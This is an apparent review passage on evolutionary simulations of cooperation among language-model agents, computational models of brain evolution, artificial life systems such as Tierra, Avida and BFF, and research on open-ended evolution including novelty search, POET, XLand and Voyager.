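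Cooperation in such a game depends on reputation. The simplest rule, image scoring, raises a player's reputation for helping and lowers it for refusing. Helping only players with good reputations can keep out defectors if qb > c, where q is the chance of knowing the recipient's reputation. If b is twice c, q must exceed one half. But players who help everyone do equally well while there are no defectors, and if these players become common, defectors can return. More stable rules let a player refuse to help a defector without losing its good reputation. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) found, in an experiment without inheritance, that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not apply such a rule by default. They approved of helping and disapproved of refusing in almost every case, much as image scoring does.

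In the donor game, three of the five populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more generous over the generations. Their first-generation agents gave away 50 to 54 per cent of their resources on average, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the two populations where cooperation failed. All five GPT-4o populations became slightly less cooperative. These are old models, so how they rank matters less than how sensitive the results were to small differences at the start.

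Selection may not have caused these changes. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, so the model's tendencies when rewriting strategies could have made the population more cooperative. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows how to check for this. Its agents did not interact with each other, but they inherited instructions for doing arithmetic that a language model had rewritten. In a control experiment where chance alone decided which agents survived and reproduced, average accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 per cent. With only ten runs, this rise was not statistically significant, but it is large enough that experiments on cooperation need the same control.

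Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, separated selection from rewriting by fixing the strategies in advance. Four models from 2025 and 2026 each wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Populations of twelve agents then evolved by a Moran process, in which agents with higher payoffs are more likely to copy themselves and each copy replaces another agent. The process ran until only one type remained. The table compares how often the aggressive type won with how often it would win by chance.

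| Starting population | Aggressive wins (%) | Expected by chance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 2–27 | 33 |
| Equal numbers, 10% of moves reversed | 14–40 | 33 |
| Eight aggressive agents of twelve | 12–65 | 67 |
| Eight aggressive agents of twelve, 10% of moves reversed | 52–77 | 67 |

When agents made no errors, selection worked against aggression for every model and style of prompt, even when most agents were aggressive at the start. Errors removed much of this effect, because accidental defections set off retaliation, as they do with tit for tat, and cooperators lost much of their advantage.

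Cooperation is even harder in larger groups. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who each chose a language model and told it to act either selfishly or for the group. The models' strategies played three games: contributing to a common fund, preventing a disaster that requires enough contributors, and harvesting a resource that regrows. Users then tended to copy others who had earned more. The table shows the results after 2,000 generations, with welfare scaled from 0 (the worst possible outcome) to 100 (the best).

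| Game | Group-minded users, groups of 4 (%) | Welfare, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 (%) | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common fund | 40 | 65 | 11 | 4 |
| Disaster | 18 | 57 | 9 | 23 |
| Shared resource | 56 | 91 | 19 | 15 |

Larger groups weaken the incentive to contribute to the common fund, because the game doubles each contribution and divides it equally among all members. A contributor of 1 gets back 0.5 in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Assortment also disappears in large groups. If half the users are group-minded, one in sixteen random groups of four contains only such users, and their success can spread. A random group of 64 practically never contains only group-minded users. The strategies also depended only on how many players had cooperated in the previous round, not on which ones, so a player could not refuse to help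 a defector without withdrawing help from everyone else.

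## Whether rivals or partners favour greater intelligence

To refuse help to a defector, a player must be able to recognise it and remember what it did. The defector does better if it can hide its intentions. Many biologists suspect that problems like these helped to produce human intelligence. If so, they might also favour intelligence in artificial agents.

Any explanation of greater intelligence has to account for the energy a brain uses. McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, note that the human brain makes up 2 per cent of body weight but uses 20 per cent of the body's oxygen and 25 per cent of its glucose. Selection should shrink a brain whose benefits don't outweigh this demand. Yet brain size in the human lineage has tripled over the past four million years.

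### Four explanations for large brains

The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis holds that large brains evolved in an arms race between rivals, who tried to outwit each other through deception, manipulation and alliances. The social brain hypothesis, which some writers treat as the same idea, puts more weight on managing relationships in a close-knit group. The ecological hypothesis holds that large brains evolved to solve the problems of finding, storing and processing food, and the cultural hypothesis that they evolved for learning from others. Like an arms race, cultural learning could cause runaway brain growth, because better learners leave more knowledge for the next generation to learn. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* (2021) treats the Machiavellian and cultural hypotheses as the two main candidates for explaining such runaway growth.

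Comparisons between species have not settled whether social life favours greater intelligence. *Why big brains?* (Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara, 2021) found that diet and other ecological factors were consistently associated with brain size in primates, but also found some support for a link with social life. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions to social and foraging challenges in primates* (2024) found that the distance a species travels each day, a rough measure of how hard food is to find, predicted whole-brain size better than population density did. For the frontal pole, at the very front of the brain, the two mattered about equally. *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds* (Hardie and Cooney, 2022) compared 1,886 bird species and found social effects that did not run in the direction the social brain hypothesis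 predicts.

Even a strong correlation between group size and brain size would not show whether large groups favour big brains or big brains make large groups possible. Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, accept that every hypothesis has sound evidence, and argue that some of the factors caused brain growth while others were consequences of it or constraints on it. Models can help identify the causes because a researcher can change one pressure and watch what evolves.

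### Networks that decide whom to trust

McNally and colleagues asked whether social dilemmas alone could favour larger brains. They evolved populations of 50 small neural networks that played either the repeated prisoner's dilemma or the repeated snowdrift game. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a drift. Each would rather let the other shovel, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck.

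| Payoff per round | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 | 5 |
| Both defect | 2 | 1 |
| Defecting against a cooperator | 7 | 8 |
| Cooperating with a defector | 1 | 2 |

If players met only once, cooperation would vanish from the prisoner's dilemma but settle at 23 per cent in the snowdrift game.

Each network received both players' payoffs from the previous round and produced a probability of cooperating. Between input and output, it could have up to ten neurons for computation and ten for memory. A network with none of these neurons kept repeating its first move. McNally and colleagues measured intelligence by the number of these neurons and deducted 0.01 points per round for each one. Mutations could add or remove neurons and change the connections between them. The team ran each game ten times, for 50,000 generations each time.

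In every generation, McNally and colleagues calculated the covariance between the networks' fitness and their number of neurons. A positive value means that networks with more neurons tended to have higher fitness, even after the penalty for having those neurons. Selection for more neurons was strongest while cooperation was rising from the level expected when networks meet only once.

The table compares a network that plays tit for tat in the prisoner's dilemma with two strategies that need no neurons. It gives each one's average payoff per round, minus a penalty for any neurons, assuming that tit for tat needs five neurons and that matches are so long that the first round hardly matters.

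| Opponents | Always defect | Always cooperate | Tit for tat, five neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All always defect | 2 | 1 | 1.95 |
| Half always defect, half tit for tat | 2 | 3.5 | 3.95 |
| All tit for tat | 2 | 6 | 5.95 |

In this model, neurons benefit a network only in a mixed population. They are wasted when everyone defects, because no opponent will return a favour, and when everyone plays tit for tat, because there is nobody to guard against. In the simulations, unconditional cooperators spread once cooperation was common, which allowed defectors to return, so cooperation rose and fell in cycles. The benefit of intelligence comes from having partners, but a network needs intelligence to get that benefit only because some partners cheat.

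Clever strategies could also create selection for cleverer ones. Some networks stopped cooperating with opponents that always seemed to defect, while others cooperated at first to gain trust and then defected. In the snowdrift game, selection for neurons grew stronger as strategies like tit for tat became more common, though the correlation was modest, at 0.20. In the prisoner's dilemma, the correlation was 0.55 when at least half of all moves were cooperative, and slightly negative otherwise. At low levels of cooperation, the networks that gained from having neurons were mostly "mean" ones that cooperated only occasionally.

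Having more neurons did not make the populations more cooperative on average. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation tended to be lower when the average network was larger, although it also reached greater extremes.

McNally and colleagues suggest that close relatedness may hold intelligence back, because relatives can help each other unconditionally and don't need to keep track of favours. This would fit the social insects, which cooperate closely despite having very small brains. Living among relatives doesn't always favour simplicity, since Jha and colleagues' machine-code programs grew more complex when they met only their neighbours. But those programs had no memory of past partners, and complex code is not necessarily intelligent.

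### An arms race over mates

Gavrilets and Vose, in *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence* (2006), modelled rivalry without cooperation. In populations of about 50 to 150, males invented tricks, learnt tricks from one another and used them in contests over mates. Genes controlled learning ability and cerebral capacity, which is roughly the number of tricks a brain can hold. Both traits lowered the chance of surviving to adulthood:

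v = exp(−½[(a/2)² + (s/2)²])

Here a is learning ability on a scale from 0 to 1, and s is capacity as a share of the maximum allowed. In one set of runs, learning ability evolved to 0.33 and capacity to 85 per cent of the maximum. This gives v = 0.90, so about one in ten offspring died young because of the burden of its brain.

Learning ability and the capacity to store what is learnt both started at zero and stayed close to it for thousands of generations. Neither is useful without the other, so having just one only reduces survival. A lineage had to acquire both by chance and keep them long enough for its members to pick up useful tricks. With realistic settings this took between 5,000 and 25,000 generations. Both traits then rose rapidly, until capacity reached the model's limit and further learning ability reduced survival enough to cancel out the extra matings it brought.

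Stronger competition produced larger brains. Capacity evolved to 57.0 out of 64 when a male who won every contest could mate with the equivalent of 20 females, but only to 47.5 when he could mate with five.

The tricks became simpler as the brains grew. Complex tricks gave males a bigger advantage, but simple ones were easier to learn and so spread faster from brain to brain. The arms race filled large brains with many easy tricks, a discouraging result if the aim is general intelligence.

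In their model, Gavrilets and Vose assume that every trick helps and that knowing more of them wins contests. They present the model only as a test of whether the Machiavellian hypothesis is plausible. The model also doesn't isolate rivalry as the cause. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* (2020) uses it to illustrate the cultural hypothesis, since any skill could drive the process if it is demanding, passes accurately between individuals and improves reproduction.

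Rivalry between groups may favour a different ability, that of working together. *Collective action and the collaborative brain* (Gavrilets, 2015) presents a later model in which this ability was more likely to evolve first through conflicts between groups. Groups could then use and improve it in dealing with nature.

### Feeding a human-sized brain

A pressure can favour bigger brains and still produce nothing like a human one. González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, therefore looked for conditions that would give a brain of about 1.3 kilograms in a body of about 50. Their model follows females from birth and divides the body into brain, reproductive tissue and everything else. It works roughly like this:

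1. Genes determine how much energy goes into growing each tissue at each age.
2. The brain uses some of its energy to learn and remember skills, at a cost based on measurements of real brains.
3. Skills help the female obtain energy by solving problems alone, with a partner, against a rival, or with a partner against another pair.
4. The energy pays for maintaining the body, for growth and for reproduction, and selection favours the growth pattern that leaves the most descendants.

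González-Forero and Gardner searched through the possible mixtures of problems for the one whose adults came closest to modern humans.

| Type of problem | Effect on brain size | Share in the best match (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone against nature | Larger | 60 |
| With a partner against nature | Smaller | 30 |
| Against a rival | Larger or smaller | 0 |
| With a partner against another pair | Usually smaller | 10 |

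In this model, cooperation shrinks brains, because an individual can rely on a partner's skills instead of using resources to acquire its own. The 30 per cent is therefore not cooperation's contribution to brain growth. The shares are the settings that made the model fit, not measurements of how early humans spent their days.

Competition between individuals could enlarge the brain, but it left bodies too small because energy became so hard to obtain. Some arms races collapsed because, once rivals had large brains, individuals did better by reproducing early than by putting energy into a brain or body. Human-sized brains evolved only if additional skill kept bringing in more energy, rather than soon making little difference. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture may have made this possible by giving skilled individuals more to learn.

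These results and those of McNally and colleagues could both be true of the same animal, although they seem to contradict each other, because the brain has different tasks in the two models. McNally's networks use their neurons only to decide whether to cooperate. González-Forero and Gardner's females never make that decision, so they have no use for a brain that can detect cheats. The first model shows that choosing partners can reward intelligence, and the second shows that having skilled partners can make it less necessary.

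*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) changed the explanation for brain growth by following the model's evolution over time instead of calculating only its end point. In the model, selection acted directly only on the number of mature ovarian follicles, which determines fertility, so a large brain was not an advantage in itself. Brains grew because mutations that increased brain size also tended to increase the number of follicles later in life. Difficult ecological problems and lasting returns to learning created this link by changing how the body developed.

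*Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) describes the human brain in its model as a by-product of selection for fertility. This is partly because the model holds survival constant and makes fertility depend only on follicles, so no other trait can be under direct selection. The brain is still useful in the model, since skills bring in energy, and a larger brain indirectly raised fitness early in its evolution. The finding is a good reason not to infer that selection directly favoured a trait just because the trait is large, uses a lot of energy and is useful.

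González-Forero and Gómez-Robles also compared the model with fossils. It reproduces the adult brain and body sizes of six human species, but the growth leading to those sizes is often unrealistic. On a rough conversion to real time, Neanderthal brains reach their final size much too early, and those of *Homo habilis* swing between 400 grams and almost a kilogram before stabilising. The match to adult sizes is also weaker evidence than it looks, because González-Forero and Gardner chose both the mixture of problems and the returns to learning to produce it. Still, the best match has lasting returns to learning only in species later than *Homo erectus*, and stone tools suggest that knowledge started to accumulate around then.

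### When learning from others pays

*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) models how culture could drive the growth of brains. But learning from others works only if they know something. *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* (Taylor-Davies, 2026) studies this problem using simulated agents that forage for mushrooms. Each mushroom has two to six features, such as its colour or whether it has spots, and a hidden rule makes some combinations poisonous. An agent gains a point of fitness by eating a safe mushroom, loses a point by eating a poisonous one, and dies if its fitness runs out. Its capacity is the average number of features it notices on each mushroom.

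All agents could learn by trial and error. Social learners could also copy another agent's action or treat its judgement as evidence about the rule. Taylor-Davies started with 200 agents that learnt only by trial and error and let social learners appear by mutation. To separate selection from chance, he compared each result with runs in which being a social learner made no difference to behaviour.

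Selection for social learning was strongest when agents had an intermediate capacity to notice things. When agents notice very little, their neighbours' judgements are little use, and when they notice nearly everything, they can manage alone. In some conditions, social learning was harmful. An agent that adopts a false belief keeps making mistakes, whereas one that copies a bad action makes only that mistake. But if most agents copy actions, too few find anything out for themselves.

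Capacity also changed whom it was best to learn from. At low capacity, a few lucky agents knew much more than the rest, and copying the fittest worked better than following the majority, but the reverse was true at higher capacity. A majority's accuracy depends heavily on how accurate its members are. If eleven agents judge independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 75 per cent of the time. That falls to about 25 per cent if each agent is right only 40 per cent of the time.

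When capacity could evolve too, it rose steadily, and the population switched from copying the fittest to following the majority. However, the model imposed no penalty for greater capacity, and agents could identify the majority or the fittest individual without error. Taylor-Davies expects that adding a penalty for social learning would narrow the range in which it is beneficial.

### Why a larger brain is often a disadvantage

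Outside such models, intelligence does have drawbacks, and selection often favours less of it. In *Counter-gradient variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis*, Nengovhela, Ivy and colleagues (2023) link smaller brains in mountain rodents to the large amount of energy that brain tissue needs. Gavrilets and Vose expect cognitive abilities to decline in modern societies as social success brings fewer additional offspring. In Avida, hosts that started with the hardest logic function became simpler even when parasites were present.

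In software, a network needs computing time instead of food, and a birth canal doesn't limit its size. The designers may choose not to penalise extra neurons, but that would not make intelligence useful. If neurons carried no penalty in the prisoner's dilemma table, tit for tat would earn 6 among its own kind, the same as a network with no neurons that always cooperates. Selection would stop removing the extra neurons, but it would not favour adding more.

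Each of these models shows that, under its own assumptions, some pressure is enough to favour more neurons, tricks, brain tissue or perception. None tests whether the resulting ability carries over to a new kind of problem, which general intelligence would require. Gavrilets and Vose suggest that a brain evolved for social competition could later serve for technology and language, but the males in their model face no problem except winning contests. McNally and colleagues' networks have at most 20 neurons and play a single game. The researchers propose having networks play several games at once, so that what a player learns about an opponent in one could guide its moves in another.

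The task can also limit how much intelligence is worth having. Taylor-Davies let capacity evolve in a world where mushrooms had four features. The ability to notice a fifth feature would not help an agent that can already notice all four.

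## Why evolving systems stop producing new abilities

In most artificial worlds, the inhabitants improve for a while and then change very little, even though mutation and selection continue. Life on Earth, by contrast, has kept producing new abilities for billions of years. Researchers call a process open-ended if it keeps producing new and more complex abilities without a fixed end point. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) wrote in *Open-endedness* that even the most sophisticated evolutionary algorithms soon exhaust whatever their search space contains.

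### Tierra

Around 1990 the biologist Thomas Ray tried to start open-ended evolution in a computer. He describes the system, Tierra, in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*. He hoped for something like the Cambrian explosion, when most of the main animal groups appeared, so he skipped the origin of life and wrote the first organism himself.

This ancestor is a program of 80 instructions. It finds its beginning and end, claims a free block of memory and copies itself there. Tierra's memory holds about 60,000 instructions, and every program gets a share of the processor's time. Once the memory is 80 per cent full, the system starts deleting programs, mostly old ones and ones that make errors. It also occasionally flips random bits. Nobody scores the programs. They can read and run their neighbours' code but cannot overwrite it.

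Parasites usually appeared within a few million instructions. One flipped bit could make a program treat a marker in the middle of its code as the marker at its end. Its offspring had only 45 instructions and no copying routine, and reproduced by running a neighbour's routine instead. Programs of 79 instructions evolved that resisted these parasites, and later a parasite of 51 instructions got round the resistance. Other programs made parasites copy them and drove the parasites extinct. Their descendants shrank to 61 instructions by relying on similar neighbours to pass control back to them, until cheats with 27 instructions began to intercept it.

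A longer run produced a trick that human programmers also use. The ancestor's copying loop took four useful steps and two bookkeeping steps to copy each instruction. The evolved loop repeated the useful steps three times before doing the bookkeeping, so copying three instructions took 14 steps instead of 18.

New inventions then became rarer. In Ray's longest runs, programs stayed near their original length for between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions, jumped to lengths of about 400 to 800, and stayed in that range for as long as he observed them. Another researcher later measured the complexity of Tierra's programs in a similar run and found that it had not risen, although the programs had grown longer. Almost every invention Ray reports is a way to copy faster, exploit another program's copying or resist being exploited, which were the only ways to succeed in Tierra.

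### Why intermediate steps have to pay

Avida, the system that Zaman and colleagues used for their parasites, can reward programs for abilities other than reproduction. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used it to study how a complex ability evolves. Each population started with 3,600 copies of a program that could reproduce but not perform any logic function. A program that evolved one of nine such functions received extra energy, which let it run more instructions and so reproduce faster. The simplest functions doubled its energy. EQU, which compares two strings of bits and marks the places where they agree, multiplied it by 32.

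Lenski and colleagues then changed which functions earned a reward.

| Functions that earned energy | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tried more programs, an average of 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million when every function was rewarded. They tried more because their programs stayed shorter and reproduced faster. But there are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of 50 instructions, and without a reward for simpler functions, selection did not favor programs that had only some of the parts EQU needs. In the population that Lenski and colleagues examined most closely, the first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions for it, and 22 of those 35 also served simpler functions.

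The evolution of EQU depended on having enough rewarded steps, but no particular step was necessary. Each of the eight simpler functions was missing from at least one of the 23 programs whose offspring first performed EQU.

Some of the steps reduced fitness. In the same closely examined population, the mutation just before EQU appeared destroyed a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared too. Three of the 23 successful lineages depended on a harmful mutation immediately before EQU appeared. A search that always discarded the worse variant would have missed those lineages, which is also a reason for the Darwin Gödel Machine to keep its weaker agents.

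The result also explains why the programs stop gaining new abilities. People wrote the list of nine functions, and a program that performs all of them can only become more efficient.

### Self-copying programs from random code

Tierra and Avida both begin with an ancestor written by a person. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the hard part of evolution is getting from random material to something that can reproduce. The experiment began with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. In each round, the simulator joined strings in pairs, and the two strings in a pair could rewrite each other, as in Jha and colleagues' later experiment. Only 10 of the 256 possible bytes were instructions. Two of these copied a single byte, so a program needed a loop to copy itself whole.

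Self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, even though there was no fitness function. Takeovers were about as common without random mutations, but they occurred in only 0.3 per cent of runs lasting 128 rounds. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that the self-copiers came mainly from programs rewriting one another, not from mutation or a lucky start.

Two years later, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), a team that included two of the same researchers, revised this conclusion in *BFF*. The original experiment could detect a self-copier only once it had spread. The new team built a detector that tests each program directly, and counted how many programs they had to check before they found the first self-copier.

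| Source of new programs | Programs checked, on average |
|---|---|
| Programs rewriting one another | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The byte 64 helps because it can set the reading and writing positions exactly one program apart. Random search was therefore up to fifty times faster than interaction, but only after someone who understood the language had chosen which bytes to favour. The next stage still required interaction, because a self-copier that never interacts with another program has nothing to overwrite.

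The programming language matters even more. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, self-copiers took over within 1,000 rounds in nearly every run. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, the shortest self-copier that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 bytes long, and none appeared in billions of executions. A variant that allowed a 25-byte self-copier also produced none. So reproduction can start easily where a short self-copier exists, and most of the difficulty of open-ended evolution comes afterwards.

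### Measuring open-endedness

Ray described Tierra as open-ended, and others disagreed, so researchers needed a test. In 1992 the philosopher Mark Bedau proposed evolutionary activity statistics. Each component of the system, such as a gene or a whole genotype, has an activity counter that rises for as long as the component survives. Some components survive by luck, so the researcher also runs a "shadow" population with random births and deaths, and counts only activity above the level seen there. A system gets the highest grade if new components keep passing that level and total activity keeps growing.

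Stanley and colleagues say that an artificial world called Geb got this grade, but they were not satisfied, because observers could see creatures learning to chase one another and not much else. They suspect that part of the problem is subjective. For example, bicycle gears are an innovation only to someone who lives in a world with hills and wants to climb them.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, put the observer into the definition. A system produces a series of artifacts, which may be designs, programs or successive versions of an agent. An observer who has seen the first t of them tries to predict a later one, number T, and makes an expected error ℓ(t, T). The system is open-ended for that observer if two conditions hold:

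- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later artifact T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

With invented numbers, the errors might look like this.

| Artifacts seen | Error on the 10th | Error on the 20th | Error on the 30th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 6 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 9 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Prediction errors grow along each row, which means that later items keep getting more surprising. They shrink down each column, which means that studying more of the past makes an item easier to predict. A television that shows only static fails the novelty condition, because once the observer has learnt what static is like, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. A television that keeps switching between unrelated channels fails the learnability condition, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next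 one.

Whether a system is open-ended depends on who observes it and for how long. A series of new aircraft designs may be open-ended to an engineering student, incomprehensible to a mouse and already familiar to a much more intelligent alien. Hughes and colleagues also allow a system to be open-ended when observed for a month but not when observed for a year.

This definition is more exact than earlier ones, but it may be too broad. In 2017 Jonathan Brant and Kenneth Stanley evolved mazes together with robots that solve them, where each had to meet only a minimum standard against the other to reproduce. Stanley and colleagues speculate that after a billion years such a process might produce mazes the size of the solar system. Ever larger mazes could well satisfy both conditions, since each is harder to predict than the last and experience with smaller ones helps in predicting it. Whether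 they count as ever new abilities depends on which of their features the observer has chosen to predict, which the definition doesn't specify.

### Rewarding novelty instead of progress

One suspected cause of stalling is the fitness function. If designers reward fast walking, selection discards a new movement that is slow at first, even if it could have led to something better. Joel Lehman and Stanley responded with novelty search, which ignores the goal and rewards behaviour only for differing from an archive of earlier behaviour.

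For a robot in a maze, the behaviour might be the place where it stops. The robot's novelty score is then the average distance from that place to the nearest stopping places of other robots. If the three nearest are 1, 2 and 3 metres away, the score is 2. A fitness function that rewards closeness to the exit can trap a population in a dead end near the exit. Under novelty search, stopping in that dead end earns a low score once a few robots have stopped there.

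Novelty search evolved robots that could not walk into two-legged walkers, and on average they walked better than those from a search that selected for walking ability. Later methods combined novelty with quality. Lehman and colleagues, for example, kept the best robot of each body type. But Stanley and colleagues say that all these searches stop producing anything interesting within days, because a maze has only so many places to reach and there are only so many sensible ways to walk.

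### Worlds that change with their inhabitants

In nature, organisms create opportunities for other organisms. Giraffes could not evolve until there were trees, even though trees did not evolve for their benefit. Stanley and colleagues think the artificial systems lack this process, because novelty search finds new solutions but no new problems. They set out four conditions that Lisa Soros and Stanley had proposed in 2014. Individuals must meet some non-trivial standard to reproduce, new individuals must create new ways of meeting it, individuals must decide for themselves how to interact with the world, and nothing should limit how large or complex they can become. These are hypotheses, and Stanley has since loosened the third.

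POET, which Rui Wang, Lehman, Jeff Clune and Stanley introduced in 2019, evolves problems and solutions together. The problems are obstacle courses, and the solutions are two-legged agents that walk through them.

1. The program begins with an easy course and one agent to train on it.
2. It makes changed copies of existing courses and throws out those that are far too easy or too hard for the current agents, preferring courses unlike earlier ones.
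3. Each new course gets its own agent, which trains there.
4. From time to time, the program tries agents on one another's courses and moves an agent wherever it does better than the resident.

The last step mattered most because skills learnt on one course turned out to be useful on another. This eventually let agents cross courses that the same training method could not master when it started on them directly. The other courses served as intermediate steps, as the simpler functions did in Avida, but no designer had to list them.

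POET is also limited by how it describes its courses. The first version described each course with a short list of numbers, such as the width of gaps and the height of stumps. A second version in 2020 drew the ground with small evolving networks, which can describe many more shapes. But the courses still differ only in their terrain, and Hughes and colleagues expect progress to end once agents can cross every terrain the encoding allows.

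DeepMind's XLand offers far more variety. It generates three-dimensional worlds and the rules of a game for each, and its second version has 25 billion possible tasks. The training program picks the tasks from which the agent, called AdA, can currently learn the most. AdA itself learns by gradient training, so only the stream of tasks resembles evolution. It learned to handle a widening range of tasks it had never seen, some of them without any practice. After about a month of training, its gains in new abilities began to level off. A larger network and a larger set of tasks each improved the results, which suggests that both the agent and its world had been limiting progress.

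### Language models as judges

Enlarging the set of possible tasks creates a new problem, because most tasks in a very large set are pointless. A program that measures novelty can keep finding it forever in trivial changes, such as moving the same cup to a slightly different place. Researchers have therefore used language models to identify interesting tasks. A model trained on human writing has learned much of what people find worth doing, and Hughes and colleagues regard this knowledge as the missing component that could let open-ended search work outside narrow domains.

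Voyager, a 2023 system that plays the building game Minecraft, is an early example. A language model proposes the next task based on what the agent can already do, writes a program to carry it out, and revises the program if it fails. Voyager saves the programs that work in a library, where later programs can call them. The method doesn't require changing the model's weights.

Such a judge can draw only on what people have found interesting so far, so it might have rejected the harmful mutation that led to EQU. This bias is mostly welcome when the goal is useful products, and Hughes and colleagues want humans to be the observers who count. It is more of a problem for anyone hoping to repeat what natural evolution did, since brains evolved without a judge with human taste.

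### Larger worlds

A world may also stall because its population is too small to produce many mutants, or dies out before a useful one appears. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg et al., 2025) tested this with populations that grew to more than 60,000 agents, each controlled by its own small network. With no score to guide them, agents had to find water, energy and biomass (the material for building offspring), and those that gathered enough could make a mutated copy of themselves.

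One of their maps has water along one side and a beach. Early agents wander onto the beach, fail to find their way back and die of thirst, leaving their biomass behind. As biomass piles up on land, the water can support fewer agents. The population can recover if agents evolve to walk inland, feed and return, which Bejjani and colleagues call mining. They ran four populations in each size of world. The table gives the results for agents with a compass.

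| World (cells) | Agents at the start | Evolved mining | Died out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 × 1024 | 32,768 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The number of agents at the start made no clear difference to how often mining evolved. On a map of 256 × 256 cells, populations that began with 128 agents evolved mining as often as those that began with 8,192, because all of them reached a similar size within 50,000 steps. The population a map could sustain did matter. Maps of the same size with more biomass supported more agents, and on those maps mining evolved more reliably and extinction was rarer.

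Bejjani and colleagues also asked whether one large world is better than many small ones with the same total area. Mining evolved in all four worlds of 512 × 512 cells and in 15 of 16 worlds of 256 × 256, but it did not evolve reliably in 64 worlds of 128 × 128. They take this as evidence that large worlds work differently and do not just average out chance.

That inference seems too strong. In a large world, only one lineage has to discover mining, which can then spread to the rest. If a small world had a 30 per cent chance of the discovery, at least one of sixteen such worlds would make it 99.7 per cent of the time. Another of the team's comparisons also weakens the inference. Worlds of 512 × 512 cells have sixteen times the area of 128 × 128 ones, and mining appeared in them at about six times the rate. More mutants and a lower risk of extinction could account for that.

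The compass had a larger effect than world size, raising the rate at which mining appeared about 35-fold. Only one of the twenty populations without a compass evolved mining, and all sixteen in the four smaller world sizes died out. Eyesight also helped on a map covered by water. Agents that could see their surroundings moved less and ate more, and their populations were about twice as large in worlds of 512 × 512 cells. The designers had to supply these senses because the agents could not evolve them.

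Scale made a new ability more reliable, but new abilities did not keep appearing. In the run that Bejjani and colleagues describe most fully, the agents cleared the beach by step 200,000, and the population changed little over the remaining 1.8 million steps. The agents' networks have no memory, so each agent can respond only to what it senses at that moment, which probably rules out most of the abilities that could have evolved next.

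### Open-endedness as a route to artificial intelligence

Natural evolution is the main reason to think that an open-ended process could lead to intelligence. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) compares it to an undirected research programme into intelligent computation, one branch of which led to the human mind. In 2019 Clune, one of POET's designers, turned this idea into a plan for "AI-generating algorithms". He contrasted it with the usual approach, in which researchers invent the components of intelligence one by one and must eventually fit them together. An AI-generating algorithm would instead search automatically for the network's design, the rule by which it learns, and the environments it learns from. Clune's main argument came from the history of the field. In computer vision, for instance, features learned from data had replaced those designed by experts, and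 he expected the same to happen to the rest of the system.

Hughes and colleagues make the stronger claim that any superhuman intelligence must be open-ended. Such a system would, by definition, perform a wide range of tasks better than any human, so it would have to make discoveries that human data does not contain. They argue that a model trained on a fixed collection of data cannot keep making discoveries forever, because an observer who has fully learnt the collection will find nothing new in the model's output. They accept that a rich enough data set could in principle teach open-ended discovery, but they doubt that anyone could collect it in advance, because what counts as new depends on what the system has already produced.

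Even if this argument is right, it is little reason to favour evolution, because it concerns a property that the finished system must have, and several methods might provide that property. Hughes and colleagues' first example of an open-ended system is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, because it kept finding strategies that were new to experts and that experts could learn from. AlphaGo used gradient training and self-play. Evolutionary algorithms are only one of the four paths Hughes and colleagues suggest, alongside reinforcement learning, self-improvement and the automatic generation of tasks.

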